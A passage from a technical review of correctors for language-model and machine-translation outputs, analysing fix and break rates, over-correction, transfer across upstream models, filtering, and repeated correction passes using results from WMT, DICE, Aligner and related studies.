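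Neural translations can still be improved, though. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Freitag and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to correct translations of Wikipedia pages, produced by neural systems that nobody had adapted to that kind of text. The best gains were 11.35 points for German and 12.13 for Chinese. Conversely, the 2017 German-to-English system was statistical, but its translations were already good and the best gain was only 0.26. The quality of the drafts seems to matter more than whether a neural or statistical system produced them. The 2020 result also fits Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz's prediction, which concerned only systems built for the subject area. They had recommended general-purpose systems for the next contest.

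### Perfect drafts and over-correction

Average draft quality doesn't show how many drafts a corrector should leave alone. The Russian and German translations in 2019 needed about the same amount of editing on average, but 61.4% of the Russian ones needed no edits, compared with 25.2% of the German ones. A corrector can only make a perfect translation worse, and neither of the two teams that tried Russian improved on the uncorrected translations.

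Over-correction means changing text that was already acceptable, and the harm can outweigh a corrector's improvements. The most active entry in the 2018 neural contest changed 565 sentences, improving 51 and making 430 worse. This raised the TER from 16.84 to 19.88.

The scoring exaggerates the harm somewhat. Human correctors change as little as possible, so a good rewording that the human didn't make counts as an error. To check for this, Chatterjee and colleagues also compared the results with human translations written without looking at the draft. By this measure, the best gain on the neural translations was only 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero, while the winning entry on the statistical translations gained 5.67 points. The penalty for rewording therefore doesn't explain why the neural gains were so small.

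### Translations by large language models

By 2024, correctors based on large language models could improve neural translations, even in less widely used languages. Improving drafts became difficult again in 2025, when language models wrote most of them. WMT (2025) asked entrants to make corrections "with as few changes as possible" and gave them a quality score and a list of suspected errors for each draft.

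In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report results for 6,000 translations from English into six languages. They scored the translations with a version of COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, and measured the change from the uncorrected draft. The best of the six entries raised the score by 0.020 on average, and the next raised it by 0.003. The other four lowered it by 0.006 to 0.011.

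Even the winner retranslated sentences rather than correcting the drafts, and this apparently worked better. It used the quality score to choose one of six open models for the new translation. Its gain and its gain per edit imply that it made roughly as many edits as the draft had words.

The weakest drafts still gained most. Five of the six entries improved the Icelandic translations, but only the winning entry improved the Japanese ones. Lavie and colleagues relate this difference to the quality of the drafts, since correctors improve translations less where most already score highly.

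This is weaker evidence about trained correctors than the earlier contests provide, because all the entrants prompted existing models without training them. A prompted model may be more inclined to rewrite than one trained on many examples of drafts left unchanged. Still, Padmanabhan (2025), describing the winning entry in *Submission for WMT25 Task 3*, calls over-correction a known problem of post-editing systems in general.

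WMT (2026) added a task of identifying error-free translations that can be released without human review, and it has no correction task. A corrector could use a detector of such translations to keep v close to zero.

### Are the remaining errors harder to see?

In another part of the 2025 contest, systems had to mark the errors in a translation. They were scored by F1, which is high only if a system marks most of the faulty text and little else. Measured against a human's marks, the best system averaged 13.5% and a second human averaged 47.5%. Automatic systems are evidently unreliable at this, so a corrector that has to find errors itself will probably miss many.

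But people often disagree too. The second human annotator scored 93.4% on Maasai, where annotators frequently marked the whole text as wrong, but only 12.3% on Chinese and 12.0% on Japanese. When a translation has only small faults, two careful readers may mark different words. A corrector can't learn a consistent rule from such judgements, and some of its "needless" edits may be ones another reader would have wanted.

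### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes the error depth hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer errors but that a larger share of them are deep, such as misreading the problem or reasoning wrongly. Weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which they can catch by checking. This would explain why the most accurate model in the paper fixed the smallest share of its own errors, a result the paper calls the accuracy–correction paradox.

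The paradox rests on very few errors. The three models attempted 500 school maths problems each and then tried to correct their own wrong answers:

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Fixed in one attempt | 5 (16.7%) | 45 (26.8%) | 43 (29.1%) |
| Fixed with a hint | 8 (26.7%) | 26 (15.5%) | 19 (12.8%) |
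| Fixed in up to three rounds | 6 (20.0%) | 114 (67.9%) | 90 (60.8%) |

If DeepSeek fixed errors at the same rate as the other two models combined, we would expect about eight fixes instead of five. Five or fewer would happen by chance about one time in eight. The gap with up to three rounds is much stronger evidence because it is far too large to be chance.

Each model first guessed which step contained its error, then tried again with this guess in the prompt as a hint. The paper states that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's fixes rose from five to eight. The results with hints suggest the opposite trend, since the most accurate model had the highest fix rate, although this difference is also too small to be conclusive.

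Some of the 30 errors may also be mislabeled. If the answer key were wrong for 1% of the problems, five of DeepSeek's apparent errors could be correct answers, which checking would not fix. The same five problems would hardly affect the other models' rates.

The evidence for the depth of the errors comes from labels that each model gave its own errors. DeepSeek classed 22% of its errors as miscalculations, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 and 37% for Claude. These labels are questionable, since a model that misinterpreted a problem may not detect the misunderstanding. They also don't predict the fix rates well. Claude had many more supposedly deep errors than GPT-3.5, yet it fixed a slightly larger share of its errors in one attempt.

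The models also did not need to notice an error to fix it. When asked whether their wrong solutions were correct, GPT-3.5 identified 82% as wrong and Claude only 10%. Claude probably fixed many errors by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's 82% may be weak evidence that it can recognize errors, because the test contained no right answers and a model that always replied "incorrect" would have scored 100%.

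A separate corrector may do better than these results suggest because it reads another model's text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) cites earlier tests in which models fixed an error attributed to someone else but missed the same error in their own output. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models.

Swap tests with separate correctors give mixed evidence that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to fix. Welleck and colleagues' arithmetic corrector had a lower fix rate on outputs from GPT-3 Instruct than on those from the weaker GPT-3, even after retraining, but Yin and colleagues' code correctors had their highest fix rate on outputs from the strongest model. Harder remaining errors are common in mathematics, but the pattern doesn't always hold.

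### Needless rewriting of right answers

The *DICE* experiments of Li and colleagues show that a corrector can badly damage a stronger model's answers even when it has trained on that model's drafts. The upstream model, Qwen2.5-72B, first answered each question in ordinary prose. A corrector with 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters then had to produce the answer in a fixed XML layout. An answer counted as correct only if both its layout and its content were correct. The test set had 500 questions from each of four datasets and 229 from a fifth.

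Li and colleagues compared their corrector with two others. The Aligner-style corrector learned to turn the draft into the dataset's own answer. The CoBB-style corrector used Kim and colleagues' method of training on right and wrong reasoning. In this case Qwen2.5-72B wrote the right reasoning, and the wrong reasoning came from unrelated questions. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, followed by the average over all five datasets:

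| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model fine-tuned to answer alone | 25.6% / 40.0% | 46.4% / 56.0% | 63.4% / 63.3% |
| Aligner-style corrector | 46.2% / 65.9% | 51.0% / 64.6% | 61.8% / 70.0% |
| CoBB-style corrector | 94.2% / 81.1% | 92.8% / 81.7% | 92.2% / 82.0% |
| DICE | 95.2% / 85.2% | 95.6% / 85.7% | 94.2% / 85.0% |

When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the XML itself, with two examples in its prompt, it scored 61.8% on GSM8K and 58.0% on average. Most of its lost points came from formatting errors, so these scores understate the accuracy of the prose drafts that the correctors received. Li and colleagues plot that accuracy without giving figures, but we can estimate it for GSM8K. The 1.5B DICE corrector finished at 95.6% and turned fewer than 2% of all answers from right to wrong, so at most 97.6% of the drafts were right. A model that small probably fixed few of Qwen's errors, which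 suggests that about 95% of the drafts were right.

If so, the 1.5B Aligner-style corrector changed at least 44% of all the answers from right to wrong. The drafts it received were nearly always right, yet it scored only 4.6 points higher than the same model without a draft. The 3B version did slightly worse with the drafts than without them.

The training targets probably explain this. For mathematics, the targets were worked solutions by people who had never seen Qwen's draft. To imitate them, the corrector had to write a new solution from the beginning, and an early mistake could spoil it. For the common-sense and medical questions, the target was only the final answer. The smallest Aligner-style corrector did much better on these than on mathematics, scoring 78.6% and 86.8% against DICE's 85.8% and 88.0%.

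The mathematics result is therefore not a fair test of the original Aligner, whose training targets were edited drafts. Fine-tuning on the human solutions may even have made the 3B model worse at mathematics. It scored 75.0% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, with two examples in its prompt, and 63.4% afterward.

### Analysing the draft first

DICE trains its corrector to analyse the draft before giving an answer. The training examples come from the untrained small model, which reads a question and a draft, writes an analysis, and answers. If the answer is right, Li and colleagues keep the analysis. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the right answer as a hint, and they keep the new analysis only if it reaches that answer. This gave usable analyses for more than 90% of the training questions.

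The corrector first learns to imitate these examples. However, the analysis takes up most of each example. In mathematics there are about 135 tokens of analysis for every 25 of layout and one of final answer, so the ordinary training loss hardly depends on whether the answer is right. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to make up for this. The corrector writes 16 outputs for the same input, and each earns one point for a correct layout and one for a correct answer. The analysis earns nothing by itself. Training then favours outputs with a high relative score,

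Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where rᵢ is the score of output i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 scores.

Analysis probably helps because the text just before the final answer is now about the draft. If the corrector finds nothing wrong with the draft, the natural continuation is to repeat its answer, so the corrector no longer has to solve the whole problem to keep a right answer.

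The first stage, in which the corrector learns to imitate the analyses, supplies most of the benefit. On MATH, a 1.5B corrector trained only this way scored 75.6%, about twice the Aligner-style corrector's 38.6%. Both stages together gave 78.8%, and reinforcement learning alone gave 73.2% without any analyses to imitate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding the human solutions. Li and colleagues didn't test a corrector that learned only to copy the draft's answer into the XML.

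DICE seems mostly to copy. Its accuracy on GSM8K hardly changes with the size of the corrector, although the corrector's accuracy when working alone rises from 25.6% to 63.4%. If the corrector often relied on its own mathematical ability, a larger one should do better.

### The same correctors behind other models

Li and colleagues then used the 1.5B correctors on three other models without retraining. These are average accuracies over the five datasets:

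| Upstream model | Alone, writing XML | Aligner-style | CoBB-style | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.4% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (source model) | 58.0% | 64.6% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 63.2% | 75.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.1% | 64.8% | 75.3% | 81.7% |

GPT-4.1-mini was the best of the four models at giving correct answers in the required format. The Aligner-style corrector lowered its average by 16.3 points and the CoBB-style corrector lowered it by 5.8, while DICE raised it by 0.6.

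On GSM8K, the Aligner-style corrector cut GPT-4.1-mini's score from 96.2% to 55.2%. Unfamiliar drafts can't be the main cause, because the same corrector scored only 51.0% with Qwen2.5-72B, its source model. Retraining it in the same way on GPT-4.1-mini's drafts would probably have helped little.

A mismatch penalty is more plausible on MATH, where DICE scored 79.8% with drafts from Qwen2.5-72B but 69.4% with drafts from GPT-4.1-mini. The CoBB-style corrector fell further, from 74.8% to 59.0%. GPT-4.1-mini may have written worse prose solutions, or the correctors may have handled its style poorly.

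### A corrector less able than the upstream model

In the simplest case, a corrector reworks right and wrong drafts equally often and succeeds just as often as the small model does alone. Then u = v, and s and t both equal N, the small model's score without drafts. The gain becomes

gain = u(N − a)

The gain is negative whenever the small model is less accurate than the upstream model, and the loss grows as the corrector reworks drafts more often.

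The formula roughly estimates how often the Aligner-style corrector ignored GPT-4.1-mini's drafts on GSM8K. If the prose drafts were as accurate as GPT-4.1-mini's XML answers, a was 96.2%, and N was 46.4%. A loss of 41 points then means the corrector ignored about 82% of the drafts. Vernikos and colleagues' grammar corrector similarly pulled different PaLM models towards the same level.

A weaker corrector can still help if it can tell which drafts to rework. With s and t still equal to N, the gain is positive when

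u/v > a(1 − N) / ((1 − a)N)

If the small model is right half the time, the right-hand side equals the earlier multiplier, a/(1 − a). When the upstream model is 95% accurate, such a corrector must be 19 times as likely to rework a wrong draft as a right one. The real requirement is probably different, because the small model will do worse than its average on problems the upstream model failed and better on those the upstream model solved.

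A more capable corrector has higher s and t, which lowers this requirement. For example, MetaAligner's largest corrector gained far more on Claude's answers than its smallest did. In *DICE*, the Aligner-style corrector also improved on GSM8K as it grew, but it still scored far below the drafts it received. A corrector that ignores a strong draft needs to be nearly as good as the upstream model, which would make the upstream model almost unnecessary.

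### Correctors that add a skill, format or rule

A small corrector can still help a much stronger model with something that model does badly. Qwen2.5-72B could solve most MATH problems, but only 4.8% of its answers had the required XML layout and only 4.2% were right in both layout and content. A 0.5B corrector, 144 times smaller, raised the latter figure to 79.0%. The 1.5B corrector raised Qwen's score from 7.6% to 80.0% for JSON and from zero to 79.6% for YAML.

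Having Qwen revise its own answers didn't produce this improvement. When Li and colleagues returned the badly formatted answers to it and asked it to try again, its average over the five datasets rose only from 58.0% to 58.1%. Choosing among several of its answers didn't help much either. BBOX-ADAPTER, which uses this approach, reached only 9.4% on MATH with the smallest model, because a selector can't supply a layout that Qwen almost never produces.

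A layout fault is easy to see and repair, so u and s are high. Changing the layout doesn't change the answer, so the corrector can rework every draft without breaking many. A small model can learn to make these repairs from a few thousand examples, but it couldn't learn to solve Qwen's hardest mathematics problems that way.

The same conditions can hold for a company's preferred terms, a safety rule or the vocabulary of a specialised field. According to the organisers of the translation contests, one purpose of post-editing is to adapt a general system to a client's vocabulary and style. Even the nonsense words that Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz found were a sensible target for a corrector. They objected that the system's builders could have removed the fault at its source, but a customer of a closed translation service can't.

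The comparison should still include simpler solutions. Li and colleagues had Qwen write prose for the corrector but XML when it worked alone, so some of the gain may come from dividing the work into two steps. They didn't test a second prompt asking Qwen to convert its finished prose answer to XML, or a program that restricts a model's output to valid layouts. They argue that such programs are inflexible and can lower the quality of the answers.

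A specialised corrector also loses its advantage once the upstream model learns the rule. GPT-4.1-mini already used the right layout 95.3% of the time, and DICE gained an average of only 0.6 points. On StrategyQA, where GPT-4.1-mini's layout was perfect, the corrector lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 81.2%, a difference of about four questions. On MATH, it gave 104 more answers a valid layout, but the number of right answers rose by only ten.

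## How to make one corrector work for many upstream models

Training a corrector on varied drafts should reduce the mismatch penalty with unfamiliar upstream models. Training it on drafts that need no change should lower the break rate, and so should using a filter to select which drafts it corrects once it is in use. Controlled tests support some of these choices, but most of the tests use familiar models, or study judges and self-correcting models instead of separate correctors.

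### Drafts from several source models

A corrector trained on only one model's drafts may learn to recognise errors by that model's phrasing or layout. Across several models, phrasing and layout vary while many of the errors stay the same, so training on drafts from all of them should make the corrector rely more on the errors themselves. Giving it several drafts at once, or adding its own outputs to the training data, may help for the same reason.

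Ji and colleagues trained Aligner on drafts from several source models. They say they built a new set of 50,000 triples because PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the two public datasets they started from, contains answers only from Alpaca-7B. The new drafts came from eight open models: Alpaca-7B, three sizes of Vicuna, two of Llama2-Chat, and two Llama 2 models that Ji and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca's training data. All eight are built on Meta's Llama models, so the set covers differences in size and fine-tuning better than differences between model families.

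It is not known how much mixing drafts from several models helped. A fair test would train two correctors on the same questions and the same number of triples, one with drafts from a single model and the other with drafts from eight, then run both on the outputs of a model that had supplied no drafts. No one appears to have published such a test. In their closest comparison, Ji and colleagues ran correctors trained on different datasets on Alpaca-7B's outputs, and compared the results with those of Alpaca models fine-tuned on the same data by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The corrector trained on PKU-SafeRLHF had a net win rate of 8.7% for helpfulness and 8.8% for harmlessness, while the one trained on the mixed set had 24.4% and 21.9%. But the corrections and the fine-tuned models also differed between the two comparisons, and Alpaca had supplied drafts for both datasets.

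The evidence is better for judges. A judge reads a question, an answer and the name of the model that gave it, and the probability it assigns to the word "yes" is used as its confidence that the answer is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* compares one judge trained on graded answers from eight models with specialists, each trained on the answers of a single model. All started from the open model Qwen3-8B. The general judge was more accurate than the specialist for all eight models, by 2.2 points on average.

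The general judge also worked on two models that were absent from its training. It correctly judged 80.0% of answers from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, against 78.7% for a specialist trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 87.1% and 87.3%. There was practically no mismatch penalty, even though each specialist trained on about 10,000 graded answers from its model and the general judge trained on none. But the general judge trained on about eight times as many examples in total as each specialist, which may explain part of its success. Judging also transfers more easily than correcting, since a judge doesn't have to produce the right answer.

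### Teaching a corrector to leave good drafts alone

A corrector trained only on bad drafts paired with good answers never learns that it can leave a draft unchanged. Identity warm-up addresses this by adding a first training stage in which the target is the draft itself. The corrector then starts its main training already copying drafts, and learns where to change them. This should lower the break rate, especially when the upstream model is strong, but have little effect on the fix rate.

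Ji and colleagues tried warm-up sets equal to 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data, and found that warm-up improved the final results on both BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. They had trouble determining the best amount and put it at "10k to 50k". That range seems inconsistent with the shares they tested, since the largest, 50% of 50,000 triples, is only 25,000.

Yang and colleagues give exact figures for MetaAligner, which goes through a further stage between the warm-up and the main training. Two answers in a preference dataset can tie on one quality, such as honesty, even if they differ on others. In this middle stage the corrector reads one of the tied answers, with an instruction to make it equal in that quality, and the target is the other answer. The scores below are average win rates against reference answers when the 7B corrector revised drafts from Llama2-Chat-7B:

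| Training | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 80.83% | 49.83% |
| Without identity warm-up | 80.02% | 49.32% |
| Without equal pairs | 77.30% | 46.32% |

Warm-up added less than a point, which may be chance. The equal pairs added about 3.5 points on both datasets, but it isn't clear why. They don't teach copying, because the target is a different text from the draft, and in normal use the instruction asks for a better answer, not an equal one. Dropping that stage also left the corrector with less training data. The test used only one upstream model, so it doesn't show whether either stage makes a corrector transfer better.

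In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026), a diffusion language model that revises its own text reached 44.05% accuracy on GSM8K with the full training recipe, but only 7.51% when training no longer rewarded it for keeping tokens that were already right. When training instead left out examples of errors being corrected, the model made no changes at all. A corrector that rewrites a whole answer once would probably lose less accuracy from the first omission, because it has fewer chances to spoil a right token. Still, the two results suggest that a training set needs examples of both keeping right tokens and correcting wrong ones.

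The simplest way to supply both is to keep good drafts in the main training set as their own targets. *Aligner* also did this, but doesn't report a test of how much it helped. Having the corrector analyse the draft before answering, as in *DICE*, can also lower the break rate.

### Synthetic errors

Real drafts contain whatever mistakes the source models make. Developers can instead have a language model insert errors into good text to produce as many wrong drafts as they want, each with the original as the right answer. PURR (2023) and FAVA (2024) are early correctors trained this way to repair false statements. This method is attractive for transfer because the errors aren't specific to one upstream model, and developers can add more of any kind that the corrector handles badly. This should raise the fix rate, as long as the synthetic errors resemble real ones.

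Synthetic errors may not train a corrector as well as real ones. In *BackPlay*, a correction head trained on random tokens gained far less than one trained on the generator's own errors, with all other settings the same. Errors written by a language model should be more realistic than random tokens. Ngweta and colleagues trained correctors only on synthetic text, and these did as well on drafts from Llama 2 as on drafts from the model that had generated their training data.

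In *FACTCORRECTOR*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) built a larger dataset of this kind, called VELI5, from questions on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Half of its 17,522 drafts are the most popular human answers, and the other half are false answers that the open model Mixtral-8x22B wrote on request. Some of the false answers are absurd. When asked how the inventor of Bitcoin stayed anonymous, Mixtral replied that he used his real name and often appeared in public, a mistake few upstream models would make unprompted.

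An automatic pipeline wrote the corrections. It splits a draft into single statements, searches the web for evidence on each, and asks a language model to rewrite the draft accordingly. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues then fine-tuned a 5-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 of these corrections. They tested it on held-out VELI5 questions and on two unfamiliar datasets, biographies written by ChatGPT and answers to history questions written by Llama-3.3-70B. The score is factual precision, the share of statements that the evidence supports, and the gain is

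G = 2(S_after − S_before) / (S_after + S_before)

where S is the precision. Four models took turns as the evaluator:

| Evaluator | VELI5 (familiar) | Biographies | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Granite-4.0 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.28 |

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that the corrector generalises reasonably well, because most of its gains across five measures were zero or positive. This seems generous for precision, where the gain almost disappeared on the biographies and there was a clear loss on the history answers according to two of the four evaluators.

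The subjects and the style of question changed along with the models that wrote the drafts, so the results can't show the effect of changing the upstream model alone. They do give a rough idea of how much room the drafts left for improvement. Three of the four evaluators rated the history drafts at 84% to 89% precision, and even the full pipeline barely improved them. The biographies started at 56% to 72%, and the pipeline raised them to between 75% and 91%. But the fine-tuned corrector makes a single model call, apparently without searching, and a model of its size may lack the facts about many people's lives. If so, retraining it on biographies would recover little of that gain.

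The training targets were also flawed. When people reviewed 30 of the pipeline's corrections, they found that it had repaired 67.4% of the false statements but failed to preserve 27.7% of the true ones. A corrector that imitates these targets learns to drop true statements. This hardly affects factual precision, which is calculated only from the statements that remain.

### Choosing which drafts to correct

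A filter lowers the break rate without any change to the corrector. It is a separate judge that decides which drafts the corrector receives. Suppose it passes on a share h of the wrong drafts and a share k of the right ones. If the corrector does as well on these as on the rest, its fix rate falls from f to hf and its break rate from b to kb. The break-even accuracy becomes

hf / (hf + kb)

This is higher than before whenever h is larger than k, which only requires the filter to do better than chance. However, the wrong drafts that the filter holds back go uncorrected.

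Take the invented corrector from the earlier example, which helped a small model and harmed a larger one, and add a filter that passes on 80% of wrong drafts and 20% of right ones:

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 60% | 85% |
| Fix rate | 34% → 27.2% | 18% → 14.4% |
| Break rate | 5% → 1% | 5% → 1% |
| Break-even accuracy | 87.2% → 96.5% | 78.3% → 93.5% |
| Gain in points | 10.6 → 10.28 | −1.55 → 1.31 |

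With the filter, the corrector improves the larger model's results instead of worsening them. For the small model, the filter does slight harm because it prevents more fixes than breaks. One corrector can therefore serve both models, but the filter should be looser for the weaker one.

If the filter gives a probability p that a draft is right, correcting that draft changes the expected number of right answers by (1 − p)f − pb, where f is the fix rate and b is the break rate. This change is positive when p < f/(f + b), so the break-even accuracy is also the threshold for correcting a single draft. With a fix rate of 18% and a break rate of 5%, the corrector should revise any draft whose probability of being right is below 78.3%. A threshold of 0.5, which Ngweta and colleagues used for their inspectors, would be best only if the two rates were equal.

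This rule needs probabilities that match real frequencies. The average mismatch for the general judge in *Generalized Correctness Models* was only 1.7 percentage points on Phi-3-mini's answers and 2.9 on Qwen3-32B's, although it had trained on neither model. The mismatch was larger when the questions changed, reaching 10.5 points for a judge trained on exam questions and tested on trivia. That judge still ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as a specialist trained on trivia, so only its probabilities needed correcting. Adjusting them with 5% of the new dataset, about 700 graded answers, reduced the mismatch to 3.1 points.

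The judge has not been used to filter drafts for a corrector. Its practical test was abstention, where a system declines to answer if the judge's confidence is too low. The general judge let the system answer 10.8% more questions than a specialist did, with wrong answers limited to 5% of those given. Correction is a harder use because the formula assumes that f and b are the same for the drafts the filter selects as for all drafts. The filter and the corrector may mistake the same right drafts for wrong ones. When Llama's answers disagreed, Oh and colleagues' corrector broke about half of the right drafts, so a break rate measured on all drafts could be far too low for the selected ones.

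Another possibility is to adjust the corrector itself. Ji and colleagues recorded Aligner's internal activity while it copied and while it corrected, and extracted the main direction in which the two differed. Varying how much of this direction they added during use moved the corrector between copying the draft and rewriting it heavily, and the amount of editing changed almost linearly with the size of the adjustment (R² of about 0.93). A user could turn the editing down for a strong upstream model and up for a weak one. But turning it down would lower the fix rate along with the break rate, and Ji and colleagues measured only how much the text changed, not whether the answers got better.

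### Checking a correction before keeping it

A system can also judge the revision and keep the draft if the revision is no better. The pipeline in *FACTCORRECTOR* leaves a draft unchanged if its factual precision is already above a chosen threshold, and otherwise accepts a revision only if its precision is higher than the draft's. On the history answers, where several rival methods lowered precision, the pipeline raised it slightly according to three of the four evaluators and lowered it from 69% to 67% according to the fourth. The same kind of assessment was used to select revisions and to grade the results, which weakens the evidence for even these small gains. A different assessor might have found some harmful revisions among those kept.

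Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, apply a similar rule to a whole batch at once. Their system corrects ratings and not answers. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini marks each step of a solution as sound or unsound, and experts label a sample of the same steps. If GPT-5-mini approves too few steps or too many, it receives a short description of this bias and rates the steps again. The rule has two parts:

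- Skip the second rating unless the gap between the model's approval rate and the experts' is more than 2 percentage points and more than twice its standard error.
- Afterwards, compare the gap on freshly labelled steps, and restore the old ratings if it hasn't shrunk.

The rule had these results in five tests:

| Steps rated | Accuracy | Gap in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.0% → 85.7% | 7.8 → 0.9 | keep |
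| Science | 94.2% → 96.6% | 5.8 → 3.4 | keep |
| Web tasks | 10.8% → 97.4% | 89.2 → 2.6 | keep |
| Web tasks, half of them unsound | 50.8% → 61.0% | 0.4 → 38.6 | skip |
| Logic | 94.4% → 94.0% | 4.8 → 4.8 | undo |

The rule rejected the one change that lowered accuracy, but it also ruled out a 10-point gain on the balanced web tasks. It uses only approval rates, and a rater that errs equally often in both directions has no gap in approval rates to close. Accuracy can also mislead here, because experts approved 91.6% of the mathematics steps, so a rater that approved everything would be more accurate than the corrected one while catching no errors. For a corrector of answers, the better check is T − A on a labelled sample, which compares fixes directly with breaks.

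A batch rule is cruder than a filter. It can stop a corrector from doing harm when used with a new model, but it can't keep the corrector's fixes while discarding the errors it introduces. However, it doesn't need a judge to assess individual drafts.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues also found some transfer between models. When they gave GLM-5.2 the description of GPT-5-mini's bias unchanged, GLM-5.2's accuracy on the mathematics steps rose from 84.4% to 87.5%. The description suited GLM-5.2 because both models were too strict about calculations and checks.

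### When the upstream model changes

Someone who corrects a closed model also has to notice when the model changes. Two versions can differ a great deal, as GPT-3 and GPT-3 Instruct did in Welleck and colleagues' arithmetic tests. Those versions had separate names, but a provider can also update a model without renaming it. A judge that takes the model's name as input can use it to predict correctness. In a test in *Generalized Correctness Models* where the judge saw only the letter of the chosen answer, training without the names lowered its accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. If the model changed but kept its name, what the judge had learned about that name would be out of date.

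Murugaboopathy and colleagues warn that a description of a rater's bias can become outdated in the same way, and advise rechecking it whenever models or prompts change. The straightforward way to check a corrector is to run a fixed set of questions with known answers at regular intervals, with and without correction. This gives A and T, and comparing the answers one by one also gives f and b.

The set has to be fairly large. Let F be the share of all drafts that the corrector fixes and B the share that it breaks. The gain is F − B, and its standard error on n questions is

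√[(F + B − (F − B)²) / n]

For the larger model in the invented example, before any filter, F is 2.7% and B is 4.25%, a net loss of 1.55 points. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the loss could easily be chance. The loss reaches twice its standard error at about 1,150 questions. If the answers aren't known in advance, experts need to grade only the questions where the draft and the revision give different answers, because the others can't affect the gain.

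The next step depends on which number has changed. If the upstream model has become more accurate while f and b are unchanged, there are fewer errors left to correct, so retraining can gain little. A stricter filter may be enough, or it may be better to switch the corrector off. If f has fallen, the new errors may be unfamiliar to the corrector or harder to fix, and only a trial retraining on fresh drafts can show which. With GPT-3 Instruct, retraining recovered most of the fall on one set of problems but only about a third on the other.

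The remedies differ widely in how much labeled data and computing they need. Recalibrating a judge took about 700 graded answers. Murugaboopathy and colleagues used 500 to 1,000 expert labels to diagnose a rater and another 100 to 500 to check the result, and the second round of rating cost $0.30. Training a corrector takes far more of both. Each of Aligner's 50,000 triples needed a written correction or an approved draft, and people produced about 27% of them. Yang and colleagues report 243 hours of GPU time to train the 7B MetaAligner on all three of their datasets.

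Fresh drafts from a strong model also contain few errors to train on. If the model is right 95% of the time, someone has to grade 20,000 drafts to find 1,000 wrong ones. Mixing the wrong drafts with the old triples would reduce how many new errors are needed and should help the corrector keep working for the models it already serves.

Changing the corrector's instruction takes much less work, if the corrector can follow instructions. Ji and colleagues added a request for more helpful answers to Aligner's prompt and ran it on drafts from Llama3-70B, a model newer than any in its training set. The corrected answers beat those from the same corrector without the request by a net 14.0%. A request for more harmless answers gained only 2.1%, so an instruction can steer the corrector toward a different goal, but it won't always improve the answers much.

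## Applying a corrector more than once

A corrector's output is also an answer to the prompt, so the corrector can take it as input for another pass. The second pass is a transfer problem even when the upstream model is the source model, because the corrector is now correcting its own output. This output contains fewer of the errors the corrector repairs easily and more of the errors it missed or introduced.

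Swapping the upstream model should matter less on the second pass than on the first. Two upstream models may write very different drafts, but by the second pass the same corrector has rewritten both sets. Applying the same random process to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them, and usually reduces it. However, the rewritten drafts may still be unlike anything in the corrector's training data.

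Running the same corrector repeatedly is the simplest option. Developers can also run a different corrector on the first one's output, correct each sentence before the upstream model writes the next, or retrain the upstream model on corrected answers.

### The repeated-pass formula

Suppose the fix rate f and the break rate b stay the same on every pass. If accuracy is a₀ before correction and aₜ after t passes, the formula for one pass gives

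aₜ = f + (1 − f − b)aₜ₋₁

Accuracy stops changing at a\* = f/(f + b), which is the break-even accuracy. Subtracting a\* from both sides shows that each pass multiplies the distance from a\* by 1 − f − b, so

aₜ = a\* + (1 − f − b)ᵗ(a₀ − a\*)

The larger model in the invented example started at 85%, with f at 18% and b at 5%. Its accuracy falls to 83.5%, 82.3% and 81.3% over three passes, approaching 78.3%. The small model started at 60%, with f at 34% and b at 5%, and its accuracy rises to 70.6%, 77.1% and 81.0%, approaching 87.2%. As long as f + b is below 1, each further pass moves accuracy in the same direction as the first, but by less each time. If an oracle stops the corrector from changing correct drafts, b is zero and accuracy climbs towards 100%.

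In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang and colleagues tested this formula on models that revise their own answers. They measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy for eight models on eight datasets. They also set Llama-3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100% by replacing its first answers with mixtures of right and wrong ones, and it ended at the same accuracy each time.

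These experiments suited the formula well because the model received the question again with its latest answer and sampled its reply at random, so even an unchanged answer had another chance of being corrected. Yang and colleagues did not test separate correctors.

### Why the rates change between passes

Constant rates are a bad assumption when some errors are much easier to fix than others. The first pass removes many of the easy ones, so the fix rate falls on the next. The invented corrector fixes 50% of unit errors but only 10% of logic errors. Suppose also that every right draft it breaks ends up with a logic error. Tracking each kind of error separately gives very different results from the formula:

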